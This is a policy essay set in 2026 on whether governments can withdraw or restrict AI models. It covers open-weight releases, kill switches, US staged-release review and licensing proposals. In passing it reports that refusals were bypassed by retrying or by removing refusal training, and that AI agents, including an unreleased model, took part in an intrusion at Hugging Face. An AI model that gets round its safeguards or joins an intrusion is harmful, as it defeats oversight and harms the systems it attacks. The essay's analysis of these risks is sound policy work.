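In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested it soon afterwards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* ranks it as the most capable open-weight model for hacking at the time. If the model proved dangerous, a government that wanted to withdraw it would need many different people to act.

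| Who would have to act | What they could stop | Who could order them to |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Its own paid service and its own downloads | The Chinese government |
| Websites that host model files | New downloads from those sites | The government of each site's country |
| Cloud companies that sell access to the model | Use by their customers | The government of each company's country |
| Everyone who has downloaded the weights | Use on private machines | Their own governments, if officials could find them |
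| Anyone who has made a modified version | Use and copying of that version | Their own governments, if officials recognised the model |

Z.ai, the websites and the cloud companies could probably cut off most casual users' access to the model within hours. But nobody has a list of the private copies. If, for example, 10,000 people had downloaded the weights and 99% of them deleted their copies on request, 100 people would still have copies, and any one of them could put the model back into circulation.

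The model's safeguards would not help much either. Monitoring, filters and user bans all require control over access, and people who have the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. AISI met little resistance in its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused some of the hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

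People still need hardware to run their copies, so controls on data centres could limit how much they use the model. This limit weakens over time as smaller models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less.

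### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. It measured this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 on the simulated attack.

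It is less clear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so its newer figures suggest that the gap is narrowing. But in October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of hacking ability. AISI also warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

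The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's index, the four-month gap would become nearly eight months. The analysis also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

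A model several months behind the frontier can still be used to do damage. Epoch's researchers reported in October that they had used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. They did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### What a halt on closed American models would achieve

If the United States stopped its companies from developing more capable closed models but did nothing about open ones, open-weight developers working at their current pace would catch up in about four months on general ability and in four to seven months on hacking. This is close to the six months that MIRI's team estimated for a US-only pause. After that, the most capable models in the world could be open ones, which nobody can withdraw.

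The calculation assumes that the followers would keep their pace even if the leading developers stopped advancing. The followers can now train on the answers of leading models, copy published methods and see which approaches have worked for others. After a halt, they could still learn plenty from existing models, but they would have to find the next improvements themselves.

If the gap is g months and the followers slow to a fraction s of their former speed, they need g/s months to catch up. At half speed, they would close a four-month gap in eight months, and at quarter speed, a seven-month gap in 28 months. They could also speed up if researchers and investors who could no longer work on closed American models moved to developers elsewhere. No good evidence supports any particular value of s, because the frontier has never stopped moving.

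AISI describes the gap as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If the followers kept their pace, a halt would not give defenders more time to prepare for the abilities that closed models already have. It would help by stopping American companies from adding new abilities.

### Britain's refusal of a national switch

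In early September 2026 Lord Clement-Jones proposed a kill-switch amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would let the British state shut down a malfunctioning model in an emergency, and he argued that ministers lacked a clear legal power to do so. The Cabinet Office rejected the idea on 11 September, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" while people elsewhere could still build or misuse it. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects calls for ‘kill switch’* (2026), the government preferred to rely on developers' own responsibility, AISI's research and stronger cyber defences, though officials were still considering targeted measures.

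Ministers also turned down a more ambitious request from more than 70 MPs and peers, who had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The government said this was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

The government's argument is strong against using a national switch to halt development, because even if Britain blocked GLM-5.2, criminals abroad could use it against British hospitals. The argument is weaker against Clement-Jones's proposal for an emergency power. According to Arab48's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026), such a law could in theory let the authorities shut down a dangerous model running in a British data centre. That would be worth doing even if the same model kept running elsewhere.

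Critics of the switch also object that it may be used too late. Arab48 notes that some attacks by AI agents went undetected for months and were largely over by the time anyone found them.

One reply to the government is that control may not have to cover the whole world at first, because most leading developers of closed models are in the United States. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks having switches is better than not having them, but he wants British politicians to focus on persuading Washington to slow development. Otherwise, he warned, American superintelligence would overwhelm Britain even if it had switches, as Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. His advice makes sense for closed models but would do much less about Z.ai.

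Other countries also have some influence through their markets. Britain could require a tested shutdown mechanism in any AI service sold to British customers, and a developer that wanted their business would have to build one. A company might abandon a small market rather than comply, so such a requirement works better in a large market or when several countries act together. It has little effect on open-weight models, which people can download without buying anything.

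A partial control can also create a useful delay. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues for slowing AI development while models are around human level, so that companies can test them and improve their alignment methods. Even a few months could help, but a government would need to decide in advance how to use them, because trailing developers would be catching up throughout.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

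A limit on GLM-5.2's successors would need China's cooperation. The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

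In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China AI dialogue was meant to let each side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. He also expected them to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. The Chinese state news agency gave a more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human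 control".

None of these commitments limits training or the release of weights. They resemble the first steps of MIRI's staged approach, but it is unclear whether either government wants to go further. In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. But he also said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent argued that keeping American labs ahead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

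Open release may be an especially hard subject for the dialogue. Xi has urged countries to adopt open-source AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He presents this as an alternative to expensive Western systems. A limit on publishing weights would require him to give up part of that policy, whereas a warning about an incident would require very little of him. Trump and Xi should have another chance to discuss AI in December, when they are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

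### Stolen weights

Theft can put a closed model beyond its developer's control too. Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. He proposes a law requiring companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models.

If he is right, a halt in the United States alone would achieve much less. A foreign developer with stolen weights would start level with the American companies instead of four to seven months behind. An order like Lutnick's would disable the original model but not the stolen copy, which the developer could keep running and train further during the halt.

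A long halt would also give thieves more time to steal model weights. If, for illustration, the chance of a successful theft were 2% a month, the chance of at least one in two years would be 1 − 0.98^24, or about 38%. Companies could reduce this risk by storing unreleased models offline, but not models still serving customers, because the servers need the weights to run them.

Theft is still less harmful than open release in that far fewer people would get the model, because a government that steals one has good reason to keep it secret.

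### The case for open release

AISI uses open-weight models in some of its own safety research. Organisations can run these models on their own machines without sending private data to a developer, and can adapt them to particular tasks. The models can also be much cheaper. A run of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lower cost helps defenders with small budgets, but it also helps attackers.

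Nobody can take an open-weight model away from its users, which is useful to anyone who depends on it. If Legion LegalTech had built its product on one, its developers in Canada would not have lost access in June.

Jeremy Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that requiring AI models to be safe would concentrate power. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, or a computer, will never do harm, so a regulator that insists on safety will let the public use models only through restricted services. The few people with full access would then have a great advantage over everyone else, and others would try to get the weights by bribery, blackmail or theft. Howard would rather regulate harmful uses than development, and let many people study and use the models so that more experts can find and counter threats.

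Later events support part of this argument. When Lutnick partly lifted his order, about 100 approved organisations could use Mythos 5, but the public could not. Howard also argues that developing a model cannot itself be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That claim fits less well with the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in a developer's own test, where developing a model and using it were hard to separate.

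His argument also depends on defenders gaining at least as much from open models as attackers do. This may be true for software, where a defender can fix a flaw once for everyone, if users install the fix in time. It is more doubtful for biological weapons. Publishing weights also spreads power less evenly than it may seem, because a company with 100,000 chips can run far more copies of a model than a university with a few.

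### Why the decision before release matters most

A developer can withdraw a hosted model if problems appear after release, but it can't withdraw published weights, so it has to find an open-weight model's problems beforehand. Suppose a dangerous flaw is discovered after release. If the developer of a hosted model needs three days to withdraw it, while defenders need a year to protect themselves against an open one, the danger from the open model lasts about 120 times as long. The developer should therefore be much surer that a model is safe before publishing its weights than before selling access to it.

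Outside testing often comes too late to affect a developer's decision to release a model's weights. In its report on GLM-5.2, AISI said it would test Kimi K3, another open-weight model, once its developer had published the weights. Such a test can warn defenders, but it can't stop the release. To affect the decision, a test would have to happen before release and measure what the model can do after someone has removed its training to refuse.

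A developer could also sell access to the model for several months before publishing the weights. It would see how people misused the model while it could still withdraw access, and defenders would have longer to prepare. The delay would hurt users who need a private or modified copy, and would hurt the developer if a rival published first.

The decision about GLM-5.2's successors belongs to Z.ai and, if it intervenes, the Chinese government. American and British officials can only try to influence that decision. The exchange on pre-release testing that Bessent expects may therefore do more about open-weight models than a kill switch in the United States or Britain.

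## Government review and staged release in the United States

Review before release matters most for open-weight models, but the US government's review system covers only closed ones. No statute requires review or staged release, but by the summer of 2026 officials were examining leading companies' models before public release. In June they asked OpenAI to release first to a small group of approved customers.

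### The steps of a staged release

A staged release usually starts with the people a developer can supervise most closely. The table combines recent American practice into five steps, though companies sometimes skip a step or run two at once.

| Step | Evidence | Who decides whether to go on | Grounds for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | The developer's tests of dangerous abilities and its own attacks on the safeguards | The developer | The model is more dangerous than expected, or the test environment isn't secure |
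| Government testing | Results from official testers, who may get a version without safeguards | The developer, though officials can ask it to wait | Testers find a serious ability that the safeguards don't contain |
| Trusted partners | Real work by a few vetted organisations | The developer, sometimes with officials helping to choose partners | A partner leaks access or gets past the safeguards |
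| Restricted public access | Monitoring of many users, with the riskiest functions withheld | The developer | Users reach the withheld functions |
| General access | Incidents, complaints and outside research | The developer, unless a government intervenes | A fault is too serious to fix while the model stays in service |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which examined the safeguards on Fable 5, does much of the government's testing. By May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what a user could do after bypassing the safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated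 older agreements, which brought all five major American labs into voluntary testing. It also reports that CAISI has no permanent legal standing.

The partner step shows how a model behaves in ordinary work, but on a small scale. Suppose 20 companies each send a new model 10,000 requests a day for 13 days, or 2.6 million in total. If each request independently has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a fault, the partners have about a 93% chance of seeing it at least once. If the odds are one in 100 million, their chance is under 3%, yet the fault would occur about once a day in a public service that handles 100 million requests daily. Trusted partners also have little reason to misuse a model, so their experience is weak evidence about what criminals would try.

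### Mythos Preview and the order of 2 June

Anthropic limited access to a model before the government had any procedure for doing so. The Information reported that in April 2026 Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, with selected partners instead of the public. The public got a model of that class only in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with additional safeguards.

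The Mythos announcement also led to President Trump's executive order of 2 June, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up the following procedure:

1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
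3. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the partner step, so the public may wait considerably longer. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

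The NSA's threshold depends on what a model can do, so unlike a compute threshold, it doesn't weaken as algorithms improve. But officials can apply it only to a model that already exists, and the order mentions only cyber capabilities. A model that made it easier to build a biological weapon, but was no better at hacking than its predecessors, would not meet the threshold.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statutory basis. However, the disclaimer applies only to that section and does not limit the government's other powers. Ten days later, Commerce used one of them, export control, against Anthropic. Developers also can't enforce the disclaimer in court, because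 the order creates no legal rights against the government.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order still builds much of what a mandatory system would need. If Congress ever wanted licensing, the government would already have a way to determine which models should require a licence.

### GPT-5.6 and the first request to wait

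OpenAI finished GPT-5.6 while agencies were still designing the procedure. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked the company to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" abilities.

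On 24 June Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Two days later OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had told officials about the partners' participation.

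OpenAI had its own evidence that a wider release was safe. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that the company tested Sol, the most powerful version, against the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself under the conditions tested. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of processing, measured on Nvidia's older A100 chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

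The safeguards worked in layers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse prohibited requests and had classifiers check its answers as it produced them. If a classifier flagged a high-risk answer, the system could pause while a larger model reviewed the conversation. OpenAI could then examine the whole account for a pattern of misuse. The preview was meant to show whether these layers stopped attackers and how often they interfered with legitimate work.

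CAISI carried out further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. According to Fortune (2026), Altman called the talks a "collaborative back and forth" and said OpenAI had made many changes during them. But the government had not yet finalised its standards for releases, so it is hard to judge whether the delay removed a real danger.

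OpenAI went along with the request but said that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. Security experts who protested against the Fable 5 order made the same argument, and the harm is real. For a delay of 13 days, it is probably modest, and some defenders may have been among the partners with early access.

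### The framework that nobody outside can read

The White House said it had completed the framework by the deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. A White House official told Axios that the document was unclassified, but that this did not mean the government would "broadcast" it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August officials presented it to a group that also included Meta and Nvidia, according to Fortune (2026). The companies could not copy or photograph it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

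What the public knows comes mostly from unnamed people who attended the meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) and Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) report these terms:

- **Coverage:** The framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It defines neither phrase clearly.
- **Timing:** Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.
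- **Security:** During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limits on which employees can use them.
- **Reviewers:** Officials from several parts of the administration take part, with no single office in charge.
- **Incidents:** Companies have no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before its release.

The order's text suggests that the access limits apply to government staff, since it calls for protection against insider risk when developers hand over their models. If the limits cover the developer's own staff, however, the framework restricts internal deployment for up to 30 days.

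The government's definition of a "state-of-the-art" model is vague, and one source summed up the approach as "you know what I mean". A company that wants to avoid review can argue that its model doesn't qualify, and an official who dislikes a company can insist that its model does. Smaller developers are even worse off, because they can't read the terms they might one day have to meet.

The framework explicitly avoids restricting open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that it was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). He is right that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, has little reason to cooperate with Washington. But the exclusion also covers American open-weight developers, whom officials could ask to cooperate. *Trump Admin Considering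 Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials said at the August meeting they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

### Astra and the withheld cyber functions

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI restricted functions as well as users. It first warned on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. The company then went back a step by pausing some of its internal work on Astra before any outsider had access.

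By 1 September OpenAI had run more tests and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Ten weeks earlier, the company had reported that Sol could not complete an attack on a browser. A review of one model is therefore little help in predicting what the next can do, even when both come from the same developer.

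OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, first to selected organisations and then to paying customers. It reserved the model's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, and the version for general users refuses advanced cyber requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), when the safeguards flag an action in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review it before it goes ahead. If another company's software is using Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops, presumably because nobody may be available to review the action.

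This kind of restriction affects ordinary users much less than a delay, since most of them never need to attack a computer. It is also easier to get around, because the model everyone uses still has the dangerous abilities and only the safeguards prevent their use. Anthropic had tried a similar restriction with Fable 5, and Amazon's researchers got past it within days.

### Licensing in all but name

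Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the arrangement is "voluntary" in name only. His main evidence is the order of events. On 2 June the president disclaimed any licensing. On 12 June Commerce forced two Anthropic models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI released it widely only after officials reportedly agreed. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to a licence, but says the steps together give the president control over the standards for a model, its early users and its release date.

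Conner accepts that the executive branch may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have treated Mythos in a similar way, but he objects to doing this in secret and without a statute. The administration could, for example, make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. It could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, but unpublished rules would make it hard for anyone to find out if they happened.

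People elsewhere on the political spectrum agree with much of this. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, calls the June order a de facto "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

After reports that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The official added that any tests or meetings were voluntary. But OpenAI itself had said it received a green light from government leaders.

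The White House seems to be right about the law, since no rule required OpenAI to get a licence before it released GPT-5.6 to everyone. In practice, though, Commerce could have responded with a letter like the one it sent Anthropic and forced OpenAI to withdraw the model the same day. The government can therefore stop a release much as a licensing authority can, but companies have no published standard to prepare for, no deadline for a decision and no obvious way to appeal.

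Conner's term still overstates how much the government controls. Officials reviewed a few companies' closed models, and the only release they are known to have delayed at this stage reached the public in under two weeks. Nobody needs permission to train a model or use it internally.

Conner wants Congress to replace the arrangement with a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also favours legislation, partly because the next administration could easily undo anything this one does by executive action.

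### Why a company would comply

No published rule penalises a company that refuses a review. The best evidence of an unwritten penalty comes from an official who told Politico that the government had imposed the June export controls "after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council. If that account is accurate, Anthropic turned down a request and lost two products the same day. OpenAI knew this when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6, but fear of a penalty may not have been its main reason. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the government on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

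A rough calculation shows how an unstated threat can work. Suppose that complying delays a release by d days, and that refusing leads, with probability p, to an order that keeps the model off the market for D days. Counting only lost time, a company should comply if

d < p × D.

If a company expected to wait 13 days, as GPT-5.6 did, and feared a ban of 18 days, the length of Anthropic's order, it should comply only if p was above 72%. But Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", and a company that feared a 90-day ban should comply if p was above 14%. Both thresholds are probably lower in practice, because partners could use GPT-5.6 during the preview, while a recall disrupts customers who have already built products on a model.

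Companies also have positive reasons to take part. The newsletter hightechir, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, points out that participation is a competitive asset because the government helps choose the trusted partners. The benchmark is classified, so a developer must ask to find out whether its model is covered. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, expects that participation may become an industry norm. OpenAI said it saw the preview as the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

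These incentives work best on large American companies that sell to the government or depend on its goodwill. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" and that "China doesn't care about that."

### The White House accord of 29 September

At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that its commitments include internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump would name someone to oversee the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

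The accord could fill a gap in the review of releases. An auditor with good access could examine how a company uses a model internally, months before officials see the model. A board committee could ask for a delay without waiting for the government. But a company that ignored its auditor would break no law, and both the auditor and the committee would depend on the company for information. The accord also commits no one to stop training.

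### What staged release can control

Staged release can delay a model, limit who uses it and withhold its most dangerous functions. The staged release of GPT-5.6 gave officials nearly two weeks for further tests while only about 20 companies had access. Selected partners had a head start of about two months over the public with Mythos Preview.

Delaying release for government review does little to slow development. If every model is released 30 days late, the best public model is always 30 days behind where it would have been, but it improves at the same rate. Developers can keep training during the wait. They may lose some revenue, but they can use the unreleased model themselves, so a longer review widens the gap between the models a company has and the models everyone else can use.

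Each decision also depends on tests that may miss dangers. OpenAI acknowledges that no evaluation can represent every product configuration, multi-step attack or real workflow. The government reportedly tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, then demanded its withdrawal days later. Returning to the previous release stage limits the damage from such a mistake if someone notices it.

The largest gap is internal deployment. Fortune (2026) reports that in the days after its public release, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face intrusion along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. The reviews before Sol's release had focused on what customers might do with it, but no customer was involved in the intrusion. Officials who ask for models close to release might never have seen the unreleased model.

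In August OpenAI warned that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they grow more capable. The government's review would not begin if a developer never put a finished model on sale, even if the developer used that model to build a more capable successor.

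## Proposals to license frontier AI development

Licensing would make frontier AI development illegal until an authority permits it, and the authority could refuse permission or later withdraw it. Under the voluntary review system in the United States, by contrast, officials who want to delay a model have to ask its developer to wait.

### What separates a licence from other rules

Under registration, developers tell a regulator who they are and what they are doing. Under reporting, they disclose particular facts, such as an incident or the size of a training run. Under review, officials examine a model, sometimes during a compulsory wait. Licensing differs from all three because a developer must have the regulator's approval before going ahead. A developer that has registered, reported or completed a review can proceed if the regulator does nothing.

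A licence requires the developer to show that a model is safe. Under a power to block a model, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, the model is legal until the government stops it, so the government has to show that it is dangerous.

A law could attach the licence to any of four things:

| Licence for | What is illegal without it | Could refusal prevent development? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer | Any frontier work by that company | Yes, at that company |
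| A training run | Starting or continuing the run | Yes, for that model |
| A model's release | Offering the model to customers | No; the company can still train it and use it internally |
| A data centre | Operating a large cluster of AI chips | Yes, if the conditions cover what the machines run |

A training licence is the earliest control on a particular model, but the authority has to decide before anyone can test the model. If the authority licenses release instead, it can use test results, but the developer has by then built the model. A developer licence avoids some of this difficulty by judging the company's security and past conduct, though these are only indirect evidence about its next model.

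### The idea since 2023

In Senate testimony in May 2023, Sam Altman proposed an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. Two months later, 24 researchers, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out a fuller plan in *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to make a released model reliably safe, and that models can spread quickly.

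Anderljung and colleagues proposed three things: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards. Licensing was one option for enforcement. They thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023 but could become justified if models posed severe risks to public safety.

American lawmakers have since moved towards weaker controls. In September 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed an independent body to license advanced models. In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced a bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (U.S. Senate, 2024), which would have put the office in the Commerce Department.

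Hawley and Blumenthal's own 2025 bill relies on testing instead. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Energy Department would run a testing programme, and developers that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part before releasing them. The bill requires only participation, so a model that did badly could apparently still be released. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that the two senators were pressing for a vote in September 2026.

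*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also working that month on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). In October Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework that comes closer to a release licence. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that independent auditors would check that a model met federal safeguards before its developer released it. This would amount to a licence if a failed audit made release illegal. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could become its chair in January.

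### Aguirre's scheme

Few recent proposals would license training itself, but *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He wants to prevent the development of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He proposes hard limits of 10^27 FLOP for training a model, to keep AI from becoming too powerful, and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one, to keep it from operating too quickly.

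The two limits are consistent with each other, since a cluster of about 100,000 H100s runs at the second and would reach the first in 116 days. Aguirre gives an example of how governments could introduce the limits in four steps:

1. **Pause.** Citing national security, the US executive branch asks companies to stop new training runs that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request covers any company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there.
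2. **American oversight.** Within about a year, developers must register training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Any fast-connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s, needs regular permission from a remote "governor", which receives data on the cluster's activity.
3. **International oversight.** The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members impose similar rules on their own chip makers and restrict exports to countries that stay out.
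4. **International enforcement.** The hardware reports directly to the agency. Limits agreed with the member states become law in each country, and the agency can lower them as algorithms improve or raise them if developers can prove that larger systems are safe.

The pause would take effect fastest, but it covers only new training runs, even though the scheme also limits inference. Existing models would stay in use, and smaller training runs would continue. The US government could also lift the pause if other countries refused to take similar steps. This condition makes the pause easier for American companies to accept, but it also means a single rival country could end it by refusing.

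The second step could bring a halt closer, because large clusters would stop, whoever owned them, if the governor stopped giving permission. It would therefore be a data-centre licence that a machine renews, with the same risks of theft and misuse as other renewable chip licences. Aguirre thinks the President or an existing agency could impose these rules without Congress. Companies would probably challenge that in court on the grounds that mandatory licensing requires a statute, as Just Security argued about the June executive order.

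Aguirre adds risk tiers that would determine the requirements for each kind of system. A "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one of the three | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
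| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | An approved safety case that guarantees limits on risk, and a kill switch nobody can remove |
| 4 | Above either computing limit | Banned | Banned |

Agents like those that broke into Hugging Face can work on many kinds of task for long periods without help, so the leading models of 2026 would probably fall into tier 3. Their developers would need one licence to train them and another to deploy them. But autonomy and intelligence are hard to measure before a model exists. A developer could say it expected a tier 2 model, register the run, and find out afterwards that it had needed a licence to train it.

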